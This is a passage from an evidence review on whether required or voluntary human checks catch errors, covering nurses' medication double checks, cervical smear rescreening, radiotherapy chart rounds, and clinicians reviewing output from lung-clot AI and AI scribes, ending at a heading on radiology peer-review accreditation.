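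A programme that keeps one reader has to decide whether that person should see the AI's result first. A second reader may notice a cancer that the first passed over because of a reassuring score, but when there is only one reader, finding a cancer that the AI scored low depends entirely on that person's attention. Readers in MASAI saw the score from the start, whereas those in ScreenTrustCAD saw no AI results until the consensus discussion. No trial has randomly assigned single readers in a working screening programme to one arrangement or the other.

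## Nursing, cytology and radiotherapy: required checks measured directly

Nurses, laboratory staff and radiotherapy teams checked each other's work under formal rules long before hospitals used AI. People make most of the errors in these fields, so the results apply to AI only by analogy. But researchers there have measured things that nobody has yet measured for AI. In one hospital, observers watched nurses give some medicines for which a double check was required and others for which it was optional. Another hospital dropped its requirement and tracked what happened. Elsewhere, researchers planted errors and counted how many a required review found.

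### Double-checking medicines in a Sydney children's hospital

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, calls for an end to this requirement, drawing on a study that Westbrook led in a Sydney children's hospital and published in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They recorded what each nurse gave and what any second nurse did. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the children's charts to find errors. The study defined errors broadly, counting any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses.

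The hospital required a double check for most medicines and left it to the nurse's judgement for some lower-risk ones, such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics. Enrolled nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, needed a double check for every medicine. The policy also required each check to be independent, meaning that neither nurse should tell the other any details of the medicine before or during the check. If one of them did, the observers recorded a *primed check*.

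| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a double check | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Doses with an independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

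An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely when a second nurse checked the dose. The ratios in the table adjust for differences between the patients, the nurses and their working conditions. Where double checks were optional, checked doses had significantly fewer errors, and the errors were less serious. The researchers found no significant difference in the number or seriousness of errors where double checks were required.

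The rule required a second nurse to check the dose independently. A second nurse nearly always checked, but almost never independently. Of the doses that required a double check, 92.5% got a primed one. The policy described each step and included a flow chart, so vague wording was not the problem. However, it had the second nurse check the medicine in the presence of the first, whereas a breast-screening service can hide the first reader's opinion on the computer. The study included only 43 independent checks, so the researchers could not tell whether independence helps.

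A check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. With about 1,800 doses a day, the hospital spent roughly 133 nurse-hours a day on required checks, which cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Whether choosing to check made the difference

The odds ratios for required and optional double checks do not differ significantly, so they do not show that double checks work when nurses choose them but fail when a rule requires them. The ratio for required checks is 1.25 times the ratio for optional checks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.91 if the two estimates are independent (z = 1.05, p = 0.29). They are not fully independent, because many of the same nurses gave both kinds of medicine, but the difference would be significant only if their correlation were about 0.7 or higher. The interval for required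 checks also includes 0.71, the odds ratio for optional checks, so required checks could have been just as effective.

The result is uncertain partly because nurses rarely skipped a required check. The comparison rests on 231 doses, some of which had a partial check that the researchers counted as none. Nobody knows why the nurses skipped or cut short these checks. If they did so when a dose looked simple, the unchecked doses would have had fewer errors anyway, hiding some of the benefit of checking. If they did so when the ward was busy, the unchecked doses could have had more errors anyway, making checking look more effective than it was.

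The medicines differed too. Nurses made 71.6 errors per 100 doses with medicines that required a double check and 34.7 with medicines for which it was optional. A second nurse may find it easier to spot a wrong number of tablets than a slip in preparing an intravenous drug. If so, the optional checks would look better even if the nurses put the same effort into both.

Nurses who chose a double check were more likely than those who did not to have less than two years' experience, and less likely to be doing something else at the same time. The analysis adjusted for both, but it could not adjust for how careful a nurse was being with that particular dose. A nurse who is worried enough to call a colleague may also measure the dose more carefully, in which case some of the benefit credited to the double check would come from the first nurse's own care.

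The types of error also suggest that the checked and unchecked doses differed somewhat. Where double checks were optional, there were 17.3 dose errors per 100 doses with a check and 29.0 without. That gap of 11.7 is larger than the overall gap of eight, so other kinds of error must have been slightly more common among the checked doses. Perhaps a second nurse is good at catching wrong amounts and little else, or perhaps nurses asked for checks on medicines prone to other kinds of error.

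Even if the whole benefit came from the second nurse, the optional checks prevented only a small share of errors, because nurses used them for only a quarter of doses. At the unchecked rate, the 1,577 doses would have produced about 583 errors. The checks prevented about 33 of these, or 6%, and took 80 minutes of checking time per error prevented. Required checks covered nearly every dose, so they could match this by preventing slightly more than 6% of the errors in the doses they covered. The study's results are compatible with a reduction of that size. If the 71 errors per 100 unchecked doses are treated as 71 faulty doses, the most favourable end of the interval for required checks corresponds to a 14% reduction.

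### Planted medication errors

Planting errors avoids some of these problems, because the researchers know how many there are and can randomly assign nurses to single or double checks. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) did this in a simulation with 43 pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check (33%) identified errors, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check (9%). With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). Four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the gap.

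In some of the double-checking pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured or hurried them. Pfeiffer (2020) points out that the simulation also included a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. A nurse who only compared the medicine with the prescription would have missed the error because the two matched. Someone who checks an AI's written summary against the AI's own list of findings would have the same problem, since a mistake could appear in both.

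A much larger simulation in 2026 tested the independent check that the Sydney nurses had almost never done. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of medicines with errors hidden among them. Each nurse worked under both single checking and independent double checking, in random order.

| | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with an independent double check |
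|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Double checks added about five minutes per set of medicines. If two nurses each missed 33.7% of the errors and worked independently, together they would find 89%. They actually found 78%. Experienced nurses found 82.5%, close to the 86% this calculation predicts for them. Less experienced nurses found 67%, far below the predicted 93%, and their double checks did no better than their single ones.

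Social loafing explains part of this. Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, but that figure seems to refer to each nurse's performance, since pairs found more errors overall.

In Sydney, inexperienced nurses chose optional double checks most often, but in the simulation, inexperienced nurses gained nothing from independent double checks. This is another reason to doubt that the second check itself accounts for the lower error rate in Sydney, although the comparison is rough because the ward checks were primed and the simulated ones were not.

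Checks can do much worse under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred but not reached the patient when the nurses did their double check, and the nurses stopped none of them. In 14 cases, they checked the faulty step but did not recognise the mistake. In the other 15, the check seems not to have covered the faulty step.

### Hospitals that dropped the requirement

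Neither the Sydney study nor these simulations compared the same work with and without a rule in a real hospital. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, came closer by studying an American unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines, except chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Nurses could still ask a colleague for a check if they had doubts, so in effect the unit moved from required to voluntary checking.

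Over 40 months, the unit gave 37,968 doses of the affected medicines to 4,417 children. The rate of reported medication errors did not change significantly (P = 0.49), and neither did deaths or length of stay. A double check had taken 9.7 minutes on average, while a single check took 1.9. Nurses' support for single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

Under the old system, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024), the nurse's computer locked until a second nurse signed off, and finding one took 7.5 minutes on average and as long as 32. The lock made the check very hard to skip, but it also delayed treatment. The article suggests that the second nurse had little left to catch, because computers now calculate doses and barcode scanners confirm that the medicine matches the order.

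But a scanner can't catch a mistake in the order itself. The same article describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin instead of 10. The scanner confirmed that everything matched, and the nurse gave the injection. Afterwards the nurse began to doubt the dose, tested the patient's blood sugar and treated the overdose. No rule required this second check, which came too late to prevent the injection but in time for this patient.

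The main weakness of Konwinski and colleagues' study is that it counted reported errors. Nurses can report only the errors that somebody notices, and a single check leaves one fewer person to notice them. Older comparisons are also hard to interpret. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria with four reported errors in seven months of single checks and five in the same months of the previous year, when it required double checks. A cancer centre in Singapore had six to eight errors a year when it required double checks and four after it ended the requirement. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an earlier comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The Sydney observers found more than 700 per 1,000 among the medicines that required a double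 check. Their broad definition of an error explains some of that gap, but incident reports probably capture only a small share of errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, wants hospitals to keep some double checks. It considers them worth the effort if hospitals use them judiciously and properly, according to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*. ISMP argues that two people who work separately are less likely to make the same mistake, whereas a checker who hears what to expect may repeat the first person's mistake. ECRI's *Double Checks for High-Alert Medications* (2021) explains that ISMP does not recommend double checks for every high-risk medicine or every vulnerable patient. ISMP's Canadian counterpart warns that requiring too many could cause "checking fatigue".

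A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. It also noted that most comparisons had not defined independent checks or measured how often nurses did them. ISMP's reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepted that good studies were lacking but still supported judicious use of double checks. That is a reasonable reading of weak evidence, and the 2026 simulation has since given it some support, at least for experienced nurses. The simulation leaves open whether a busy ward can get nurses to check independently, though according to Westbrook, the nurses who took part overwhelmingly said it could not.

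ISMP and Westbrook both want fewer double checks, but they differ on who should choose the cases. ISMP would have hospitals decide in advance where a double check is worthwhile, so checks would still be required, but in fewer cases. Westbrook would let nurses decide, which would make checking voluntary. The Sydney study shows how often nurses chose to double-check lower-risk medicines, but not how often they would choose to double-check dangerous ones.

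Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, plan a better test in six English hospital services, which will make single checks the default and remove the electronic requirement for a second signature. Nurses will still be able to ask a colleague about one difficult step, such as a calculation, without a full double check. Observers will watch nurses giving medicines before and after the change, so the study will not depend on incident reports. It is too small to be conclusive, but its results will shape a later randomised trial.

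### Rescreening cervical smears

A trained screener searches each cervical smear under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. US law has long required laboratories to have a second person look at some of the slides that the first screener judged negative, to catch missed abnormalities.

Federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory to rescreen at least 10% of its negative cases. It must choose them at random and include some from women with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the review before the patient gets her result, and the laboratory must record both readings. The rule does not require blinding, and a reviewer can easily guess the first screener's decision because the sample contains only negatives. A supervisor must also confirm every abnormal reading, so the law requires a second check of all possible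 false positives but of as few as 10% of possible misses.

Even perfect reviewers would catch only about 10% of the misses by rescreening a random tenth of the negative slides. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, used data from a trial of AutoPap, a machine that scores slides for abnormality, to estimate that manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides it covered. That was more than three times the rate at which first screeners missed them. With d at 0.27 and s at 0.1 in the catch-rate model, the rule would catch less than 3% of the laboratory's misses. The estimate of d is rough because manual rescreening found only 11 abnormal slides.

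Rescreening with AutoPap's help missed only 34%. It lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by 5.7%, compared with less than 1% for manual rescreening. The last two figures are apparently percentage points, since Renshaw and colleagues also say that the machine reduced the miss rate by more than a quarter.

A laboratory can also have someone look briefly at every negative slide. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of this method and compared the results with full rescreening of a random tenth of negative slides. The table applies their averages to 10,000 negative smears. It assumes one minute for a rapid review and 4.8 minutes for a full rescreening, the fastest pace that US law allows for a full day's screening.

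| | Rapid review of all | Full rescreening of a random 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Smears reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed abnormal smears found | 18 | 4 |
| Missed high-grade abnormalities found | 2 | 0.3 |
| Review time | 167 hours | 80 hours |

A full review finds about twice as many misses per slide as rapid review, but rapid review covers ten times as many slides. Rapid review also flags about 200 smears for a full review, most of which turn out to be normal. Even counting the time spent on those, it finds roughly twice as many misses per hour. In this case, a quick look at every slide works better than a careful look at a few chosen at random.

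The share of abnormal smears found in a quick review depends on who does it. Montemor, Roteli-Martins and colleagues (2007), in *Whole, Turret and Step Methods of Rapid Rescreening*, had two teams review 1,000 smears for one minute each, using three ways of moving across the slide. The team trained in rapid review detected 47% to 51% of abnormal smears, and the other detected 32% to 47%. Both teams did much better on high-grade abnormalities, and the trained team found all of them, but there were only eight. The smears were a consecutive series, not just ones that a first screener had passed, so the abnormalities a laboratory misses might be harder to find.

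In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, rapid review detected 73.5% of missed smears and random rescreening detected 40.9%. The second figure must cover only the rescreened slides, because a random tenth of all slides contains only about a tenth of the missed smears. Random rescreening would then catch only about 4% of all missed smears.

Choosing slides by their likelihood of abnormality can catch more errors than choosing them at random. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested the machine on slides with known abnormalities. About 81% of slides with high-grade abnormalities scored in the top tenth, whereas a random tenth would include 10% of them. The machine was less effective at picking out milder categories, placing 38% of slides with atypical squamous cells of uncertain significance in the top tenth. Screeners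 had already found many of these abnormalities, so the machine might not rank the ones they miss as highly.

One laboratory used a machine in routine work to select negative smears for rescreening. Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, reports that the laboratory found 2.3 times as many missed smears with atypical cells, and 5.6 times as many with high-grade abnormalities, as it had with random selection the year before. But staff rescreened 7,965 of 31,240 negatives, about 25%. If they had previously rescreened about 10%, the extra rescreening alone could explain the increase in atypical cells. It could not easily explain the increase in high-grade abnormalities, although there were only 13 of these.

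A patient's risk of cancer may be a poor guide to where screeners make mistakes. Many laboratories rescreen negative smears from women who test positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Narkcham and Thrall (2021), in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, concluded that such rescreening finds little now that laboratories can identify the HPV type.

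AutoPap was useful because it could find abnormalities that people had missed. An AI's suspicion score cannot pick out that AI's own misses in the same way, so a hospital that wants to target its checks of AI needs another cue, such as a second program that makes different mistakes.

### Chart rounds in radiotherapy

Many radiotherapy departments review treatment plans at a weekly meeting called chart rounds. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* describes the usual arrangement, in which doctors, physicists and other staff go through the chart of every patient who has started treatment since the last meeting, checking the diagnosis, the area to be treated and the dose, among many other things. This arrangement fixes who gets a review and roughly when, but the details vary between departments. The reviewers see a colleague's finished plan rather than drawing up their own, so the check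 is not blinded. It can come after the patient has received some radiation.

Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, tested these weekly meetings by adding plans with simulated errors at random. Reviewers detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. Because the meetings cover every new patient, the detection rate on review is also the overall catch rate. To do as well, voluntary checkers who noticed 80% of the errors in the cases they reviewed would have to choose cases containing at least 69% of all the errors.

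Several experts take part in the meeting, but they have little time for each plan. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* cites an average of about 2.7 minutes per plan, or seven if the plan needs discussion. At 2.7 minutes each, 40 plans would take an hour and 48 minutes. Talcott and colleagues suggested shortening chart rounds and routinely planting faulty plans.

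Software can now draw up radiotherapy plans automatically, and two studies have tested how well people check them. These studies are the closest in this section to human review of AI output. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, only 25% of physicists without a checklist detected plans whose overall dose was too high or too low. With a checklist made for automated plans, 75% did. The share who noticed when the treated area did not match the prescription also rose, from 50% to 100%. Trainee physicists improved much less on that error, from 0% to 17%. Even with a reminder to check the treated area, people need to know what it should look like.

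Both groups were best at finding two errors that occur mainly with the automated system, both involving wrong positions for reference points used in planning. The researchers attribute this to the system's final report, which showed these errors clearly. How an AI presents its output may therefore affect how many errors people catch, whether or not review is required.

The other study, *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested people at two approval steps. Four physicists approved outlines of the areas to be treated, and none noticed that some slices were missing from a CT scan. Five radiation therapists checked the CT scans for approval, and four of them caught every planted error. The fifth also noticed all the errors and described them aloud, but was distracted and approved every scan anyway.

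## Hospital use of AI: who checks the output and what they miss

Outside breast screening, hospitals usually rely on one clinician to approve what an AI produces. For example, an AI drafts a note about a patient's visit and the doctor signs it, or an AI marks a scan as free of blood clots and a radiologist writes the report. The approval is required, but the clinician mostly decides how closely to check the output first.

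The gap is widest with *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the visit note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account by a clinic that uses one, states that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". But a signature doesn't show whether the doctor read the draft, so checking is voluntary in practice even though review is formally required. In the catch-rate model, a hospital that counts signatures would set s at 1, but the true s is the share of errors that are in the passages doctors read.

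The doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft was present at the visit and can check the draft against memory, but may have little time to do so. TechTarget reports a concern that hospitals will expect scribes to save time and will therefore give clinicians more work, leaving them less protected time for review.

A radiologist's approval involves more, because the radiologist has to examine the scan to write the report, but looking at the AI's evidence is still optional. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an American hospital system whose software displays an alert and a key image when it detects a clot in the lungs. The typical radiologist moved the cursor over that image for about a third of the alerts. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so they did not necessarily ignore the other alerts.

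### Lung clots at Northwell

Northwell Health, a network with 19 hospitals in New York, has published one of the largest records of people checking an AI in routine work. From September 2021 to February 2023, software from Aidoc analysed 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A radiologist also read each scan, with the AI's result available. Carey reports in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* that when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, expert radiologists decided which was right, and the hospital corrected the patient's report if necessary.

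The radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of scans, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). The experts sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of the roughly 710 disagreements. The counts below are approximate, based on the published percentages and the trade magazine RT's report of 483 clots that only the radiologists detected.

| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right | AI right |
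|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist did not | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| Radiologist found a clot, AI did not | 540 | 483 | 55 |

The AI made at least 633 errors, missing 483 clots and raising about 150 false alarms. The radiologists' measured catch rate had to be 100%, because the experts examined only scans where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. If a radiologist accepted an AI error, the scan counted as an agreement and the experts did not review it.

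Northwell's researchers also reported that radiologists working with the AI had a sensitivity of 99.2%. That figure leaves out any clots that both the radiologists and the AI missed, which would be among the roughly 29,000 scans that both called negative. The next table shows how much a few such clots would change the figure.

| Agreed negatives that hide a clot | Clots missed by both | Share of the AI's missed clots that radiologists caught | Radiologists' sensitivity |
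|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 | 94% | 98% |
| 1 in 200 | 145 | 77% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 290 | 62% | 91% |

Northwell could have experts read a random sample of the agreed negatives, without telling them the earlier results, to find out which row is closest. If they read 3,000 of these scans and found no clots, the hidden rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000, which would mean that radiologists had caught at least 94% of the clots that the AI missed. Northwell could check for false alarms in the same way with a sample of agreed positives. This would take several times as much reading as the disagreements did, but it would measure the catch rate in live practice without planting errors or changing anyone's work.

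Disagreements also don't reliably show whether the radiologist or the AI is more accurate. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers in Utrecht ran an AI on the scans of 3,316 patients after radiologists had reported them. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. Counting false alarms as well as missed clots, the AI was right in nearly three-quarters of the 95 disagreements, compared with about one in nine at Northwell.

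Some of that difference presumably comes from the AI's performance, since it missed 15% of known clots at Northwell and 3% in Utrecht. But Northwell's radiologists could also change their minds in response to the AI's output. Whenever an alert made a radiologist notice a clot, a case in which only the AI would have been right became an agreement. A radiologist could also dismiss a real clot because the AI hadn't flagged it, and then the two agreed on the wrong answer. This is automation bias, and reviewing only disagreements cannot detect it.

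The experts' verdicts are uncertain as well. In the results that Shlomit Goldberg-Stein of Northwell presented at a conference in December 2024, the AI was right in 163 of 708 disagreements (23%), twice the share in the 2026 paper. For the same set of scans, the earlier figures imply that radiologists missed about 94 clots that the AI flagged, and the later figures imply about 25. The researchers may have had some scans read again or reclassified some reports. Either way, a radiologist's measured miss rate can depend heavily on who decides what counts as a clot.

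### What agreement rates can reveal

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had no experts to settle disagreements, but they could compare radiologists with one another. In the 62,915 scans from the period when AI was in use, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of the results where it flagged a clot. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But only about a tenth of the scans showed a clot, so radiologists who never saw the AI's results would probably also have agreed with its negative results more often than its positive ones.

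Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others rejected almost none, and neither experience nor time of day made a clear difference. The radiologists who looked at the AI's key images least often (for 8% of alerts) and those who looked most often (45%) both rejected 19% of its flagged clots, while a group in between (26%) rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked least bypassed the AI and those who looked most vetted it carefully, which would mean that different habits produced the same rejection rate.

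Follow-up scans provide only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected. In 54% of these cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

An agreement rate is more useful if the hospital knows from separate tests how often the AI is wrong. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from an AI that is 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". That radiologist overruled the AI only once, so caught at most one of its roughly five errors. But a radiologist who overrules it five times may have caught five errors or rejected five correct results.

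### Visit notes written by AI

Hospitals can compare an AI scribe's draft with the text the clinician signed, and three deployments have produced figures from this comparison. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments of the Inova health system in Virginia. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports on 20 doctors in one department. Doctors could choose whether to use the scribe, but those who did were expected to review its draft before it became the final note.

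| Setting | AI notes | Changes to the draft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Davis clinics | 7,545 | 14.9% of notes unedited; median 9% of words changed | Not measured |
| Inova emergency departments | About 27,000 | Share unedited not reported | Editing time about the same as for ordinary notes |
| Single emergency department | 248 | Median 50 words added, none deleted | About 45 seconds to read a draft (estimate) |

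The UC Davis figure for unedited notes covers only the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply data. Doctors there rated 356 drafts for errors and found none in 68% of them, so they had good reason to leave many more drafts unedited than they did. Because every unedited note could have been correct, the figure does not show that doctors signed one note in seven without checking it.

Some of the unedited drafts may have contained serious errors. The doctors judged that 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong medication dose or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. If doctors were as likely to edit these drafts as any others, just under 1% of all notes, or about 60 of the 7,545, would have been both seriously wrong and unedited. The real number could be zero, if doctors always noticed these errors,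 or considerably higher. Taylor and colleagues did not track whether the errors remained in the signed notes.

An edited note does not show that the doctor checked it for errors, because doctors also edit for other reasons. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* corrected mistakes and restored missing details, but they also rewrote text to suit their specialty and to satisfy billing and legal scrutiny. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 real visits and found changes to orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses, which matter more to patients than changes in style. A count of changed words does not distinguish between the two kinds of edit.

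Personal habit also affects the count. At UC Davis, one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) tracked everyday and medical terms in AI drafts and classed about 85% of clinicians as moderate editors. By this measure, the moderate editors left 5.5% of note sections unchanged, while a smaller group of heavy editors left 1.7% unchanged. The heavy editors may check more carefully, or they may just dislike the AI's prose.

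Inova's record system measured editing time from when a clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, and excluded any idle period longer than a minute. Kashiouris and colleagues then left out notes with an editing time of zero. The results therefore omit any note a doctor signed without touching the text, whether the doctor had read it carefully and found no mistakes or had not read it at all. Among the remaining notes, the median difference in editing time from ordinary notes was 0.17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one minute shorter to about a minute and a half longer.

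### Errors that remain after signing

Several audits of AI draft notes have found very different error rates. Biro and colleagues (2025) found errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%), most often omissions. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. These included wrong allergy and medication details, and physical examinations described in notes of telephone calls. The share of faulty notes ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard they applied, so a higher error rate in one audit doesn't necessarily mean that it examined a worse product.

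These audits cover the errors clinicians have to catch, but not which ones they miss. To find those, auditors would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits. The nearest published figure comes from older speech-recognition software, which types what a doctor dictates. The review *For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of such notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Like an AI scribe's errors, these were made by software, but an AI scribe's may be harder to see.

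Dictation errors often produce words that make no sense, and AI scribes make such errors too. The Dutch cardiology clinic's scribe once turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means "plant care". A doctor skimming the note would probably notice that. Fluent errors are harder to spot. The same clinic caught a line advising a patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described their cancer treatment. Omissions are even harder to spot because there is no wrong word to notice. They were the most common fault in the UC Davis drafts, affecting 18% of them.

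Those doctors found the omissions when a survey asked them about four specific kinds of error. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, though they may have spent longer reading the draft. Skitka's students did better when they were taught about typical errors as well as told to verify, so a short set of questions like these might work better as a compulsory step than a signature alone. Nobody at UC Davis tested this, because the survey was meant to measure the AI's errors and doctors completed it for under 5% of notes.

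### Replies to patients and discharge summaries

Clinicians can also discard an AI's draft, a form of checking that editing figures don't count. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 draft replies to patients, of which clinicians had used only 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69. The used drafts contained about 36 errors in total, whereas 132 drafts picked at random would have contained about 86.

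Clinicians seem to have been good at rejecting drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. A few subtler faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including a failure to say that the patient needed more urgent care. That difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so it could easily be due to chance, but it fits the simulation in which primary-care doctors missed most of the planted errors. The figures describe the drafts before editing, and some clinicians may have fixed the errors before sending their replies.

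The evidence on other documents is less informative about routine checking. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by AI and one by a doctor. Both reviewers trusted the AI's version in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. The hospital had not yet put the AI into routine use, so no doctor had signed its summaries under ordinary working conditions. *For the record* describes AI-written reports on dental X-rays that contained fewer findings than students' reports, but this comparison also measures the drafts rather than anyone's review of them.

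### Hospitals that added a second look

No hospital appears to have published error rates from before and after introducing or dropping compulsory review of AI output, or adding a forced step before signing. The closest examples are two hospitals that required a second look at certain disagreements between radiologists and the AI, but those reviews mostly caught radiologists' errors that the AI had already flagged.

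*Implementation of Quality Assurance for CTA PE Interpretation Utilizing Artificial Intelligence Monitoring* (Hasan, Molavi and colleagues, 2020) describes a hospital where radiologists sometimes overlooked the AI's alerts about lung clots. At least one disagreement between the AI and a radiologist went unnoticed for more than two weeks. In December 2019 the hospital began comparing every scan the AI flagged with the radiologist's report. Over four months the AI flagged 335 scans. The AI's result and the report differed on 115 of them, and a second review found 18 overlooked clots. In 13 cases the radiologist had not seen the alert, and in the other five it had arrived late or not at all. Seventeen of the 18 patients then received blood thinners.

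Hasan and colleagues also ran the AI on 912 earlier scans as a baseline and found that radiologists had missed 20 of 103 clots, or 19%. During the new programme, radiologists initially missed 18 of 238, or 8%. The second look can't have directly caused that fall, because it came after the radiologists had written their reports, but it did find the 18 missed clots. The later period also included clots found on scans done for other reasons, so the two rates are not fully comparable.

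*Cross-Check QA* (2023) reports a narrower rule in another health system, which used AI to look for brain bleeds, broken necks and lung clots. A case went to a second review only if the AI flagged a likely problem, the radiologist reported none, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's result. Of 111,674 scans, 46 met all three criteria, and 26 of those were missed diagnoses. That is one missed diagnosis for every 1.8 reviews, compared with one for every 6.4 disagreements in Hasan and colleagues' programme.

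Both rules use reviewers' time very efficiently, but like the second read in MASAI, neither requires anyone to look for what the AI missed.

Hospitals already hold much of the data for a before-and-after comparison. The University of California, Irvine, has 98,331 pairs of AI-drafted and final note sections, described in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026). Inova's system logs keystrokes and signing times, and its emergency departments adopted the scribe on different dates. A hospital could stagger the introduction of a mandatory check in the same way, such as requiring doctors to confirm medications and allergies before they can sign. Clinics still waiting for the change would show whether errors were falling anyway, for instance because the vendor had improved its software.

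To measure whether the forced step reduces errors, hospitals would need an independent record of what each note should say. They would have to keep recordings of a random sample of visits, with patients' consent, and have auditors compare them with the signed notes. If the step cut serious errors from 4% of signed notes to 2%, auditors would need about 1,140 notes from each period, before and after the step, for the usual 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if a few doctors made most of the errors. UC Davis produced over six times that many in two months. The auditors would also have to apply one standard throughout, without knowing which notes came after the change, because in Fox and colleagues' audit the choice of standard alone could more than triple the error rate.

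## Accreditation rules, laws and liability

American radiologists have checked one another's work under an accreditation rule since the 2000s. To stay accredited by the American College of Radiology (ACR), the specialty's main professional body, an imaging facility must show that its radiologists regularly review their colleagues' readings. The rule matters because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors' offices and independent imaging centres for CT and MRI scans only if they are accredited. Hospital outpatient departments are exempt from this condition. The reviews check for human errors rather than AI errors, but the rule has existed long enough to show what happens when an accreditor requires review.

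### Scoring a colleague's earlier report

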